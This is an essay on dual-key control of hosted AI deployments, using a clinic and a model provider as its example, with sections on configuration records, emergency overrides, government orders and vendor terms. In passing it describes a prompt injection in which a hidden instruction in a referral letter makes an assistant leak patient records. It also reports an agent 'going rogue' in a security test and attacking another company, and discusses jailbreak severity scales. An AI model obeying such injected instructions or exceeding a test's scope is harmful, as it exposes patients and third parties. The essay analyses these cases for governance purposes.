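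Finally, permission to act should depend on the version. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent whose authority shrinks when someone replaces its model, because evidence about the old model doesn't support the same trust in the new one. When the authority changes, a counter advances and the system rejects authorisations issued before the change. In the clinic's case, U would belong to one record. If the pharmacists had let the old version send appointment reminders unsupervised, that permission would lapse when the new filter was introduced, until they renewed it.

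### The filter decision

The current configuration is record 7, and record 8 is the same configuration with the filter added. With these definitions, the proposal to add the filter has four possible outcomes.

| Provider | Clinic | What may run | What each side can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Record 8, from its start date | Either can propose another change later, but neither can remove the filter alone |
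| Approves | Refuses | Record 7 | The provider can offer a narrower filter, or openly end the service; it can't install the filter under record 7 |
| Refuses | Approves | Record 7 | The clinic can block high-dose replies in its own software, but can't make the provider install the filter |
| Refuses | Refuses | Record 7 | Both carry on as before |

The third row could arise if the provider withdrew its proposal after finding that the filter blocked too many harmless replies, while the clinic had come to like it. The clinic is better off there than the provider is in the second row, because the filter restricts the assistant and the clinic can get much the same result by blocking the replies on its own side. If record 8 had contained a new capability instead, the clinic would have had no substitute if the provider refused.

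In every row where someone refuses, the old configuration stays in place. This favours whoever prefers it, and it could leave the two sides stuck with a version that neither likes.

### Prevention and detection

"No silent override" can mean two things, and they differ a lot in strength.

Prevention means the system never runs a configuration without both signatures. If the provider's engineers tried to load the filter under record 7, the machines would not start it, or the clinic's software would reject the result.

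Detection means that an unsigned configuration can run, but the other party will soon find out. Let T be the longest acceptable delay. If an unsigned configuration starts at time t, the party that didn't sign must have evidence of it by t + T. The evidence should be good enough to show to a third party, such as a court or another customer. One example is a statement, signed by the provider, that a given reply came from a configuration the clinic never approved.

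If the clinic sends 40 replies an hour and the limit T is one hour, up to 40 replies could go out under the unapproved filter before the clinic knows. If T is a working week of 40 hours, up to 1,600 could. A week may be acceptable for reminders about opening times, but even an hour is long for dosage advice. For the clinic's data veto, detection always comes too late, because the patients' questions have already been sent.

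A detection rule must also cover the case where no evidence arrives, or the provider could avoid detection by sending nothing. The clinic's software should count a missing record as a violation and hold its messages until the record arrives.

Detection is a weaker guarantee than prevention, but it is probably easier to get. Prevention requires an enforcement point that the other party can't alter, and in a hosted service the provider owns nearly all of them. Detection requires only that evidence reaches the clinic and that the provider can't convincingly fake it. Because detection works partly by deterrence, it is more effective against a large provider with a reputation to protect than against a party with nothing to lose.

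Both guarantees should also protect the provider. Suppose the model runs on the clinic's machines and the clinic removes the filter after signing record 8. Prevention means the model won't run without the filter, and detection means the provider learns of the removal within T.

### When two approvers are really one

Two signatures are worth having only if different parties control them. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, by Wu, Wang and Zhang, gives a method for checking this. It separates the powers involved in a single action, including proposing it, authorising it, approving a specific request, issuing the command, blocking it, changing the rules for later decisions, and keeping the evidence. The method then identifies who controls each power. Everything under common control counts as one "trust domain", even if it sits in separate programs or buildings.

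The method looks at every route by which the action could happen, including software updates, password recovery and maintenance modes. For a route w, let Req(w) be the set of trust domains whose cooperation it needs. A group X can make the action happen by itself if

Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one route w.

A system has a real dual key if Req(w) includes both the provider and the clinic for every route w. A single overlooked route that needs only the provider violates this condition.

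Wu, Wang and Zhang use the example of an AI agent that transfers a fixed sum from one account to another. They take the posting of the transfer to the ledger as the event to explain, because the request, the authorisation and the command can all occur without any money moving. The system has four components: the agent, a policy service that authorises the transfer, a boundary that accepts or refuses the command, and the interface to the ledger.

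In the shared version, one domain, A, controls all four, along with their credentials and the means of updating and recovering them, so Req(w) = {A}. A can authorise its own transfer and carry it out, and none of the checks can stop it, because A can change them all. On a diagram, the transfer still passes through a policy check that looks independent and then a separate boundary.

The independent version has the same components and order of steps. Domain A still runs the agent and the policy service, but a second domain, B, controls the final boundary, the rule for accepting commands, the ledger interface, and the updates and recovery for all of these. Now Req(w) = {A, B}. A can propose and authorise the transfer and send the command, but can't get it posted without B. B operates the ledger interface, but has no valid request to act on unless A supplies one. A separately controlled domain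 keeps the evidence, including records of refusals, so neither A nor B can erase the other's records and make its own the official version.

In another of their examples, a company requires two out of three managers to approve a payment. If one identity service can recover the credentials of all three, whoever runs that service can supply both approvals, so the managers count as one approver. The clinic would have the same problem if the provider issued the clinic's signing key and could reset it when a member of staff forgot the password, because the provider could then have produced both signatures on record 8.

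To find out whether a boundary is independent of a particular party, Wu, Wang and Zhang test four things. Applied to the clinic's veto over the filter, they become these questions:

- Can the provider change what the clinic's refusal covers, for example by reclassifying filters as maintenance?
- Can it produce the clinic's approval by itself?
- Can it switch off the signature check while the assistant keeps running?
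- Is there any route around the check, such as a second copy of the model with no check at all?

The clinic's veto fails a fifth test, on evidence, if the provider can suppress every record of the refusal and also decide which account is official. A veto could pass the first four tests and fail this one, in which case it works but the clinic can't prove it was used.

The method's one serious weakness is that it can analyse only the routes someone has thought to list. Wu, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that a hidden debug interface or a shared administrator could overturn a result. Their cases are models on paper, not observations of working systems. They also applied the method to Havenlon, a protocol that shares its name with the security company where they work. Its normal route needed five domains, but a route that replaced a certificate needed only three. They left open whether a deployed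 version could be bypassed.

Separate control also doesn't protect people outside the arrangement. If a provider and a clinic both find it convenient to approve a bad filter, the patient has no key to block it. The NIST control that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts for two-person approval suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder, but a provider and a clinic can't rotate theirs.

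### Can the clinic use its key?

A veto can be well defined and independently controlled and still be of little use to a small clinic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical test. It counts someone as in control of a system only if they can detect that something is seriously wrong, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system, and reverse what was done, and if they stand to lose something by failing to act. The paper is mainly about who can say no to the companies building the most powerful AI, but it also covers hospitals. The test rests on argument and on analogies with other institutions, and three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. The test is still useful for looking for gaps in the clinic's position.

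Detection should be straightforward if the signed record arrives with every reply and the clinic's software compares it with record 7. Without the record, staff would notice only that the assistant had stopped answering certain questions, and might blame the model or their own phrasing. They could well notice before the provider did. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that hospitals, banks and airlines run into AI incidents before the model's provider does.

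To challenge the filter, the clinic needs to hear about it long enough before the start date to test it. With only one day's notice, the clinic can object but can't say much about why. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the challenger to be someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through, and they want a record of whether the challenge was accepted, overridden or ignored. At the clinic, the challenger could be a pharmacist who tests record 8 on fifty old palliative care questions and sends the provider the ones it wrongly blocks.

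Stopping is harder, even though the clinic can refuse to sign and can stop using the assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. If the clinic no longer has the staff who used to answer these questions by hand, the provider may be able to get its signature by openly threatening to end the service. The clinic would have received all the evidence it was entitled to, and nobody would have overridden its veto, but it could not refuse without losing a service it needs. Keeping a manual fallback or a second supplier may protect the clinic's veto better than any cryptography.

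A change can be reversed only if someone has kept record 7 in working order, including the old weights and filter settings as well as their fingerprints. If the provider deletes the old weights and settings when record 8 starts, the clinic can prove what it used to have but can't get it back. A reply that a patient has already acted on can't be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that for irreversible decisions, control exists only if someone can intervene beforehand, which is another reason to prefer prevention over detection for messages to patients. *R-BED* similarly marks human oversight "Refuted" if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action.

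Rosenbacke and colleagues also call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The clinic and the provider could test theirs with a drill. On a date known only to a few people, the provider would send a harmless unsigned change, such as an extra full stop in the system prompt, and both would see whether the clinic's software rejected it and how long that took. They could then restore an old record to check whether it still ran.

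The provider should face the same test, and it passes easily when it hosts the model. It can see what its servers are running and turn them off, and it has the old versions. If the model moves to the clinic's machines, most of those abilities pass to the clinic.

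## What happens when the two disagree or one must act at once?

On a Friday evening, a security researcher shows the provider that an instruction hidden in a referral letter can make the clinic's assistant email a patient's record to a stranger. The provider has a fix ready within two hours, but it changes the configuration, so it needs the clinic's signature. The pharmacist who signs for the clinic is away until Monday. Requiring two signatures doesn't determine what the assistant should do over the weekend.

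### Three defaults

When a key is missing, the assistant can carry on unchanged or stop, or one side can get its way for a limited time. The two sides need to choose in advance which of these will apply.

Leaving the old version in place until both parties agree gives whichever party prefers it a reason to delay. The clinic could block an update it dislikes by not answering emails, while the provider pays to keep the old version running. This is also a bad default for the hidden-instruction flaw, because the old version becomes more dangerous as more people learn the trick.

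Stopping the assistant during a disagreement favors whoever can do without it for longer, normally the provider. Over a weekend, the provider loses one customer's fees, while the clinic has nobody to answer its patients. If the assistant stopped whenever the two disagreed, the provider could get almost any update signed by proposing it and waiting. Stopping is usually right for single actions, though. A message about a repeat prescription can wait for a pharmacist, just as a Thor launch had to wait for both officers.

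Letting one side prevail temporarily gives it an advantage that outlasts the time limit. After two weeks with a new version, for example, the staff are used to it and the provider has reassigned the old servers, so going back seems more disruptive than keeping the new version.

The best default therefore depends on what the veto covers. Data should stay where it is, messages should be held, and for ordinary changes the old version should keep running. Urgent changes are harder, because waiting for the second key can do serious harm.

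### Two keys over Bosnia

The United Nations and NATO ran a dual key of this kind during the war in Bosnia. In June 1993 the UN Security Council authorised air power to support UN peacekeepers in and around six "safe areas". NATO agreed to fly the missions, but both organisations had to approve them. The UN had lightly armed soldiers on the ground, and in May 1995, after NATO bombed ammunition stores near Pale, Bosnian Serb forces took several hundred of them hostage.

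The UN Secretary-General's report *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999) recounts what followed in July 1995. As Bosnian Serb forces advanced on the town, the Dutch battalion there asked repeatedly for air support. On the evening of 10 July, the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, did not approve it. The next morning the Dutch expected planes that nobody had ordered, and a new request took hours to go up the UN chain of command. Janvier and the UN's civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi, approved it around midday. NATO planes dropped two bombs that afternoon as the town was falling, but the Bosnian Serb forces prevented further strikes by threatening their Dutch prisoners. These forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

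NATO couldn't strike without the UN's key, so the Bosnian Serb army could prevent strikes just by making the UN afraid to agree. The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had been in charge of UN peacekeeping at the time, and the report admits that officials feared they couldn't turn the key back once they had turned it. The problem also went beyond the two keys, because Britain, France and the Netherlands belonged to NATO but had soldiers in Bosnia, and the UN's caution probably suited them at times.

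The UN kept its key, but in late July the Secretary-General transferred it from Akashi to Janvier, who could pass it to Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia. On 28 August a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. Smith turned the UN key that evening, and NATO's bombing campaign began on 30 August, after the last exposed British peacekeepers had left Goražde.

Before it agrees to any emergency exception, the clinic could put a second pharmacist on call with authority to sign. It could then answer the provider on Friday night.

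### Should users be able to refuse at all?

The pharmacist on call might still refuse the safety repair, and there are serious arguments against giving any customer that power. One is that waiting for approval delays the repair. If a provider has 10,000 business customers with a veto each, and 99% of them sign within the hour, 100 will still be running the flawed version, and attackers will look for them.

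A refusal may also be dishonest. A customer who uses the model to write malicious software has a strong reason to veto a filter against it, and can make much the same complaint as the clinic, that the filter blocks legitimate work. When either customer refuses, much of the harm falls on people who have no key, such as the patients whose records are at risk and the victims of the malicious software.

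The objection about misuse is weaker than it looks, at least when the provider hosts the model, because users can't use their key to force the provider to keep serving them. If a malware writer vetoes a filter, the provider will probably close the account rather than serve the model unfiltered. The provider loses only the option of changing the product while still selling it as the one the customer approved.

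Ending the service is a crude way to deal with a security hole, though. The provider would have to cut off a hundred customers on a Friday night, including the clinic, to protect those customers' patients. A temporary power to install the repair without the clinic's signature would be better for both sides, as long as it does expire.

Under such a power, the provider could issue a new configuration record on Friday at eight with only its own signature. The record would be marked as an emergency, change only the flawed part, and expire after fourteen days. The clinic's software would receive notice immediately, but the full explanation could wait until other customers have the repair, since a detailed description would help attackers. Within the fourteen days, a reviewer both sides have accepted would examine the evidence.

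If the reviewer finds that there was no emergency, the clinic can return to its old version at the provider's expense. If the emergency was real, the clinic should not have an automatic right to go back, because that would put patients at risk again. It should instead be able to sign the change, propose a different repair, or leave with its data and enough time to find another supplier. The provider must not be able to renew the emergency record alone, because it could then extend its fourteen-day power indefinitely.

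The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), an American bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to suspend a model, cut off users or shut the model down after certain incidents. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't decide within five days the request would fail. The company could also go to court. Users would get notice "to the extent practicable", but the bill gives them no appeal. The order has no expiry date, so the restriction would continue, rather than lapse, if officials did nothing.

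The bill includes some useful limits. The response has to be proportionate, officials must check that the company complied, and Congress gets a report. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which is what the clinic would need.

### Defining an emergency

If the provider can call anything an emergency, the clinic has no veto. The bill's numerical thresholds are meant to prevent this. An incident counts if the system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are clear, but they measure harm that has already happened.

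The bill also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. One example is disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". If the clinic tells its assistant not to quote doses and it quotes one, that arguably qualifies, so this clause could make the numbers irrelevant.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and triggered a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. Whether the bill would cover that incident depends on whether an agent that attacks a real company is still taking part in a test. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License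 to Kill AI?*, complains more generally that it is still unclear when using a kill switch is justified.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but rates CJS-0 now that every scanner can.

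This comparison with existing tools is an improvement because it makes the assessor consider what the emergency action would prevent. However, the assessor can use judgement only to raise the final level above the calculated one, never to lower it. That is reasonable for deciding how fast to investigate, but if the same score let a provider bypass the clinic's veto, the provider could raise the score whenever it wanted to skip the clinic's signature.

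A definition could instead depend on how fast the other party can reply. There would then be an emergency when credible evidence indicates that the present configuration will probably cause serious harm before the other party has had a fair chance to reply, and that the proposed change would reduce that harm. The clinic could make emergencies rarer by keeping someone on call to reply. The table applies the three definitions to five events.

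| Event | *AI Kill Switch Act* | Anthropic's draft scale | Serious harm before the other side can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant leak patients' records | Arguably, as loss of control | Probably outside its scope | Yes, if nobody at the clinic can answer |
| The assistant quotes a dose against the clinic's instructions | Arguably, as loss of control | Outside its scope | Only if replies reach patients unchecked |
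| An agent in a security test attacks a real company | Unclear | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Someone finds a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools | Probably not | CJS-0 | No |
| The provider has a cheaper version ready | No | No | No |

The third definition fits these events best, but "serious", "probably" and "fair chance" still leave room for argument. No wording will remove it, so the parties have to rely heavily on the later review. They can also count how often the provider uses the exception. If it called 12 of its 20 changes in a year emergencies, the exception has become the usual procedure.

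### The June 2026 order

A government can override both the provider and the user. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

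Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and complains that it gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its other models available. A clinic relying on Fable 5 would have had to choose that evening between an older model it might never have tested and no assistant.

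The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the Amazon researchers' finding would score at or near zero on Anthropic's scale, and withdrawing the model prevented very little.

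On 26 June, the Commerce Secretary allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working closely with officials. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and customers had no chance to refuse this tradeoff.

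Although the government had formally only blocked access, the block let it bargain for changes, just as a provider can by threatening to withdraw. Other companies probably noticed this. On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats that request as voluntary "in name only", given what had just happened to Anthropic.

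Most of the criticism concerns how the government used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the order rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger, and that it came after customers had started to depend on the model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank hostile to the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate but wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set by statute. By October the administration still hadn't published its framework for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that this left it unclear even which models the framework covers.

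A contract between a clinic and a provider can't bind a government, but it can set out how the provider responds to a government order. The provider could promise to tell the clinic about the order the same day, move it to a version the clinic has already approved, and ask for the clinic's signature before making any new safeguard permanent.

### Cut off in the open

A provider can withdraw access without any order or emergency. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, less than a week's notice that it was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for its Claude 3.x models. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), the company had some access to the same models through other hosts, but not enough for existing demand. Windsurf removed direct access for its free users and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

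The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut access mainly because of news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He added that computing capacity was short. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. The purchase fell through, and by 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

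A dual-key rule would not have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic stopped supplying the models rather than changing them. Windsurf was an operator, so the programmers who used its tool lost access over a dispute between companies. A longer notice period would have helped them more than a veto, as would more capacity at the other hosts, which were already serving the same models and remained available after Anthropic's decision. A right to leave does little for the clinic if leaving takes two months of testing and the provider can end the service in a week.

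### One model, millions of keys

The clinic is not the provider's only customer. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and if each of them could refuse each update, the provider would have to run many different systems at once. With n updates that users can accept or refuse independently, the number of possible combinations is

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

Ten updates allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. If testing one combination for safety took a day, testing all 1,024 would take almost three years. An emergency repair would also have to work in every combination in use.

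If each update builds on the last, as retrained weights usually do, a user who refuses one update can't take the later ones, so ten updates give only eleven possible versions. The cost of maintaining separate versions depends on what differs between them. One copy of the weights can serve thousands of customers at once, but a clinic that insists on its own version needs its own machines. Separate system prompts are only text and cost almost nothing to store. Separate filters are fairly cheap to run, but they multiply the combinations to test.

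Vetoes over actions and data hardly have this problem. The clinic's software can hold messages for a pharmacist without the provider changing what it runs for anyone else. So having many users is a strong argument against individual vetoes over shared weights, but a weak one against giving users any key at all.

One compromise is for the provider to offer a few versions at a time, each with a fixed end date. If it released a new version every three months and kept each for a year, about four would be running at once. The clinic could then delay an update for up to a year, which is plenty for two months of testing, but it would not hold a true key because it could not refuse the update permanently.

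The other option is for users to share one key. They could elect a body that approves or refuses changes for everyone, so the provider runs a single version either way. Facebook let users vote directly on its policies from 2009, and the results were binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and some 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had more than a billion users, which put the threshold at around 300 million, so the vote wasn't binding and the company made the changes. Users can't realistically meet a threshold that high, but with a low one, a small organised group could block repairs for everybody.

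A small elected council would avoid the turnout problem on individual changes, but not in its own elections. Its members would need time, technical advice and access to confidential details of each change. Someone would also have to decide whether a hospital with 5,000 staff gets one vote or 5,000.

A trustee with a legal duty to act for users as a group could hold the key instead. It could employ engineers, examine a secret filter under a confidentiality agreement, and respond outside office hours. It could also refuse requests that a single clinic couldn't risk refusing, because the provider can't easily cut off all its users at once. But the trustee would have to be independent of the provider. If the provider chose it, paid it and could replace it, the provider would effectively control both keys.

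A trustee seems more workable than an elected council for urgent decisions about shared weights, and users could elect some of the people who appoint the trustee. But neither a trustee nor a council would reliably protect the clinic in the dispute over high doses. Most users have no palliative care patients and might well prefer a stricter filter, so even a trustee doing its job properly could approve one. The clinic would still need its own right to delay the change.

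## What do published rules, contracts and law give each party today?

Today the clinic can delay an update only if its contract gives it that right, and standard contracts don't. Without that right, it has the provider's documentation and published rules for its models, and some consumer and data protection law. The published rules protect the clinic much better from a misbehaving operator than from the provider.

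### Who outranks whom

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one. The table gives the order in the October 2025 version, and OpenAI's notes on later revisions list no change to it.

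| Level | Who writes the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, during a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI; the operator can change the defaults |
| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and the operator; the user can change the defaults |
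| Guideline | OpenAI | Anyone above, even by implication |

OpenAI calls the operator the "developer". A clinic that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models is a developer, and its patients are the users. If the clinic buys the assistant from a software firm, the firm is the developer and the clinic's staff are users, who rank one level below it. Under a developer-level default for medical questions, the model should inform people without giving definitive medical advice and add a short disclaimer. The clinic could turn that default off in an assistant it had built, but a nurse using the software firm's product could not, regardless of qualifications.

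An operator can't remove the root rules. Many of them forbid dangerous content, but several protect the user directly:

- The model must act only within an agreed scope, which includes a time limit, and must ask before going further even if it thinks the user would benefit.
- It must keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones.
- It must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal.
- It must try to prevent imminent physical harm, and must not encourage self-harm.
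- It must not share private information without authorisation.
- It must not quietly apply an operator's instructions in a way that misleads the user.

OpenAI's scope rule comes close to a key over actions, but it lets either the user or the operator approve a wider scope, so an operator could apparently widen it without asking the user.

The rule against misleading users has a large exception for instructions that the operator marks as confidential. Normally, if an operator tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. If the instruction is confidential, the model may apply it without mentioning it. OpenAI also allows the model to lie, as a last resort, to protect a confidential instruction. A software firm could therefore hide a restriction on dosage advice from the clinic's staff by labelling it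 confidential.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults rather than root rules. They change only on an explicit instruction, which can come from an operator. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but it only encourages operators to follow the same rule. It expects operators who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors, and it notes that users can always turn to OpenAI's own products.

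The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives Anthropic the most trust, then operators, then users. The ranking isn't strict, because users keep some protections whatever the operator wants. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should point them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should not manipulate users against their interests, demean them in ways they wouldn't want, or help anyone act illegally against them, such as by collecting their data without authorisation. Anthropic is also stricter than OpenAI about lying. Claude should basically never lie, although it may decline to reveal an operator's instructions.

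If an operator banned answers about high doses, Claude's duty to tell users what it can't help with would at least let the clinic's staff know that they had to ask someone else. But the duty applies only to the model, and the provider's filter can still delete the reply.

Under the constitution, Claude may also refuse a request from Anthropic that it considers seriously unethical, but it should not undermine Anthropic's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. A refusal might therefore last only until Anthropic trains a version that agrees, so users can't rely on Claude's willingness to refuse as a key of their own.

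Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027. A rule that humans stay in control does little for the clinic, because its dispute is with other humans.

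### Who can rewrite the rules

These documents constrain operators and, as far as training works, the models, but not the company that writes them. OpenAI (2025) called the top level of the chain of command "Platform" in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec. The blogger thezvi noticed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the chain of command now contained all the other rules, so "whoever is at platform level can change the other rules".

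According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" in September 2025 and put it above the system level, which had previously had equal authority. A hidden system message from OpenAI can therefore no longer override a root rule. In one of the Spec's examples, the model should refuse to write a forbidden story even when a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells it to ignore all safety policies. This usefully limits what an OpenAI employee can do with a hidden instruction, but OpenAI introduced the limit by editing the document and could remove it the same way.

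Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit, and people from several departments approve the final text. The company collects public comments and has made many changes because of them, but it doesn't need outside approval.

Edits to the Model Spec are fairly easy to follow because OpenAI keeps dated versions online and publishes a changelog. But OpenAI told readers in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* not to expect a blog post about every update, so the clinic would have to keep checking for changes.

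A more serious problem for the clinic is that much of a hosted system lies outside the Spec. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and says that memory, monitoring and other layers of the product also affect what users get. OpenAI also usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. If the clinic's assistant departs from the Spec, the clinic can't tell from the Spec whether the cause is a recent change, an old fault or training that hasn't caught up.

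On 10 January 2026, for example, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering in ChatGPT. It lowered the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies, and it lowered the Extended setting by mistake. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February, and its entry describing these changes is dated the same day. Users who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before for 25 days. OpenAI did not have to change the Model Spec to make any of these changes.

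### What the contracts promise

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined what AI companies commit to when they change or retire a model. On 29 October 2026, Facchini read the public documentation, policies and terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models. Facchini sorted 43 passages into seven categories, such as notice periods, changes to how a company serves an unchanged model, and cases where a different model answers under the old name. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether a second reader would agree. However, the coding table is public, and the main findings are about explicit statements that anyone can look up.

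Four of the six companies document aliases, which are general names that they redirect to newer models over time. Mistral warns that users of an alias may face changes without notice. Four also offer version pinning, which lets the customer request a named version that is meant to stay fixed. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the pinned model will stay the same, but that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In the clinic's configuration record, pinning fixes the fingerprint of the weights but leaves most other entries open to change, so the provider could add the high-dose filter without breaking its promise. In Facchini's tests, one pinned model's pattern of bias had also changed after a year under the same name.

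Requesting a model by its specific name doesn't always guarantee even the same weights. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, but the model's replies don't show it, so a clinic that had tested only the older model would have had to read the changelog to find out.

The companies also differ widely in how much warning they give before retiring a model:

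| Company | Notice in its documentation | What happened in practice | What its standard terms allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | 3 months for GPT-4.1 | Updates to the service; the customer may leave if it loses material functionality |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 | Discontinuing a service after "reasonable" notice |
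| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet for Claude Fable 5.1 | Ending the contract on 30 days' notice |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ending any API at any time without liability |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | A removal date only, for DeepSeek-V3.1 | No promise of stability without a separate order form |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in only two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's. Both companies gave half the notice their documentation promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they are reason enough for a customer not to plan around the published notice period.

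The clinic needs two months to test a replacement, so three months' notice would be enough, 60 days would leave no margin, and three weeks would be far too short. People who use ChatGPT at home often get less notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Later that year it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

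### A promise on a web page

None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. All of them reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. The notice periods are in the documentation, which makes them much weaker than contract terms.

If the provider signs a contract promising six months' notice and gives only three, the clinic can sue for breach and might recover the cost of testing a replacement in a hurry. The provider can shorten the notice period only through the contract's amendment procedure. If the six months appear only on a web page, the provider can edit the page, and the clinic would have little to sue on unless its contract incorporated the page or it could show that the page had misled it. Anthropic, for example, promises in its documentation to give 60 days' notice before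 retiring a model, but its terms let it end the whole contract on 30 days' notice.

Customers also have to find the notice. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new features but links to a separate page for upcoming retirements. A contract can require the provider to email a named person at the clinic.

Even a contractual notice period wouldn't let the clinic block a change, because the provider could break the contract and pay damages, which many contracts cap. A court might order the provider to keep the old version running, but English and American courts usually prefer to award money. The clinic has no notice term now, and adding one would still give the provider a reason to warn it properly.

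Facchini read only published terms. Large customers, including governments, can negotiate their own, and some of those may contain promises that the standard contracts lack. A small clinic will probably have to accept the standard version.

### Changes that the announcement leaves out

A provider can announce a revision without disclosing most of what it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often this happens with safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say how they will test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. These frameworks are promises to the public that the clinic generally can't enforce, though a careful clinic might well read them before choosing a provider.

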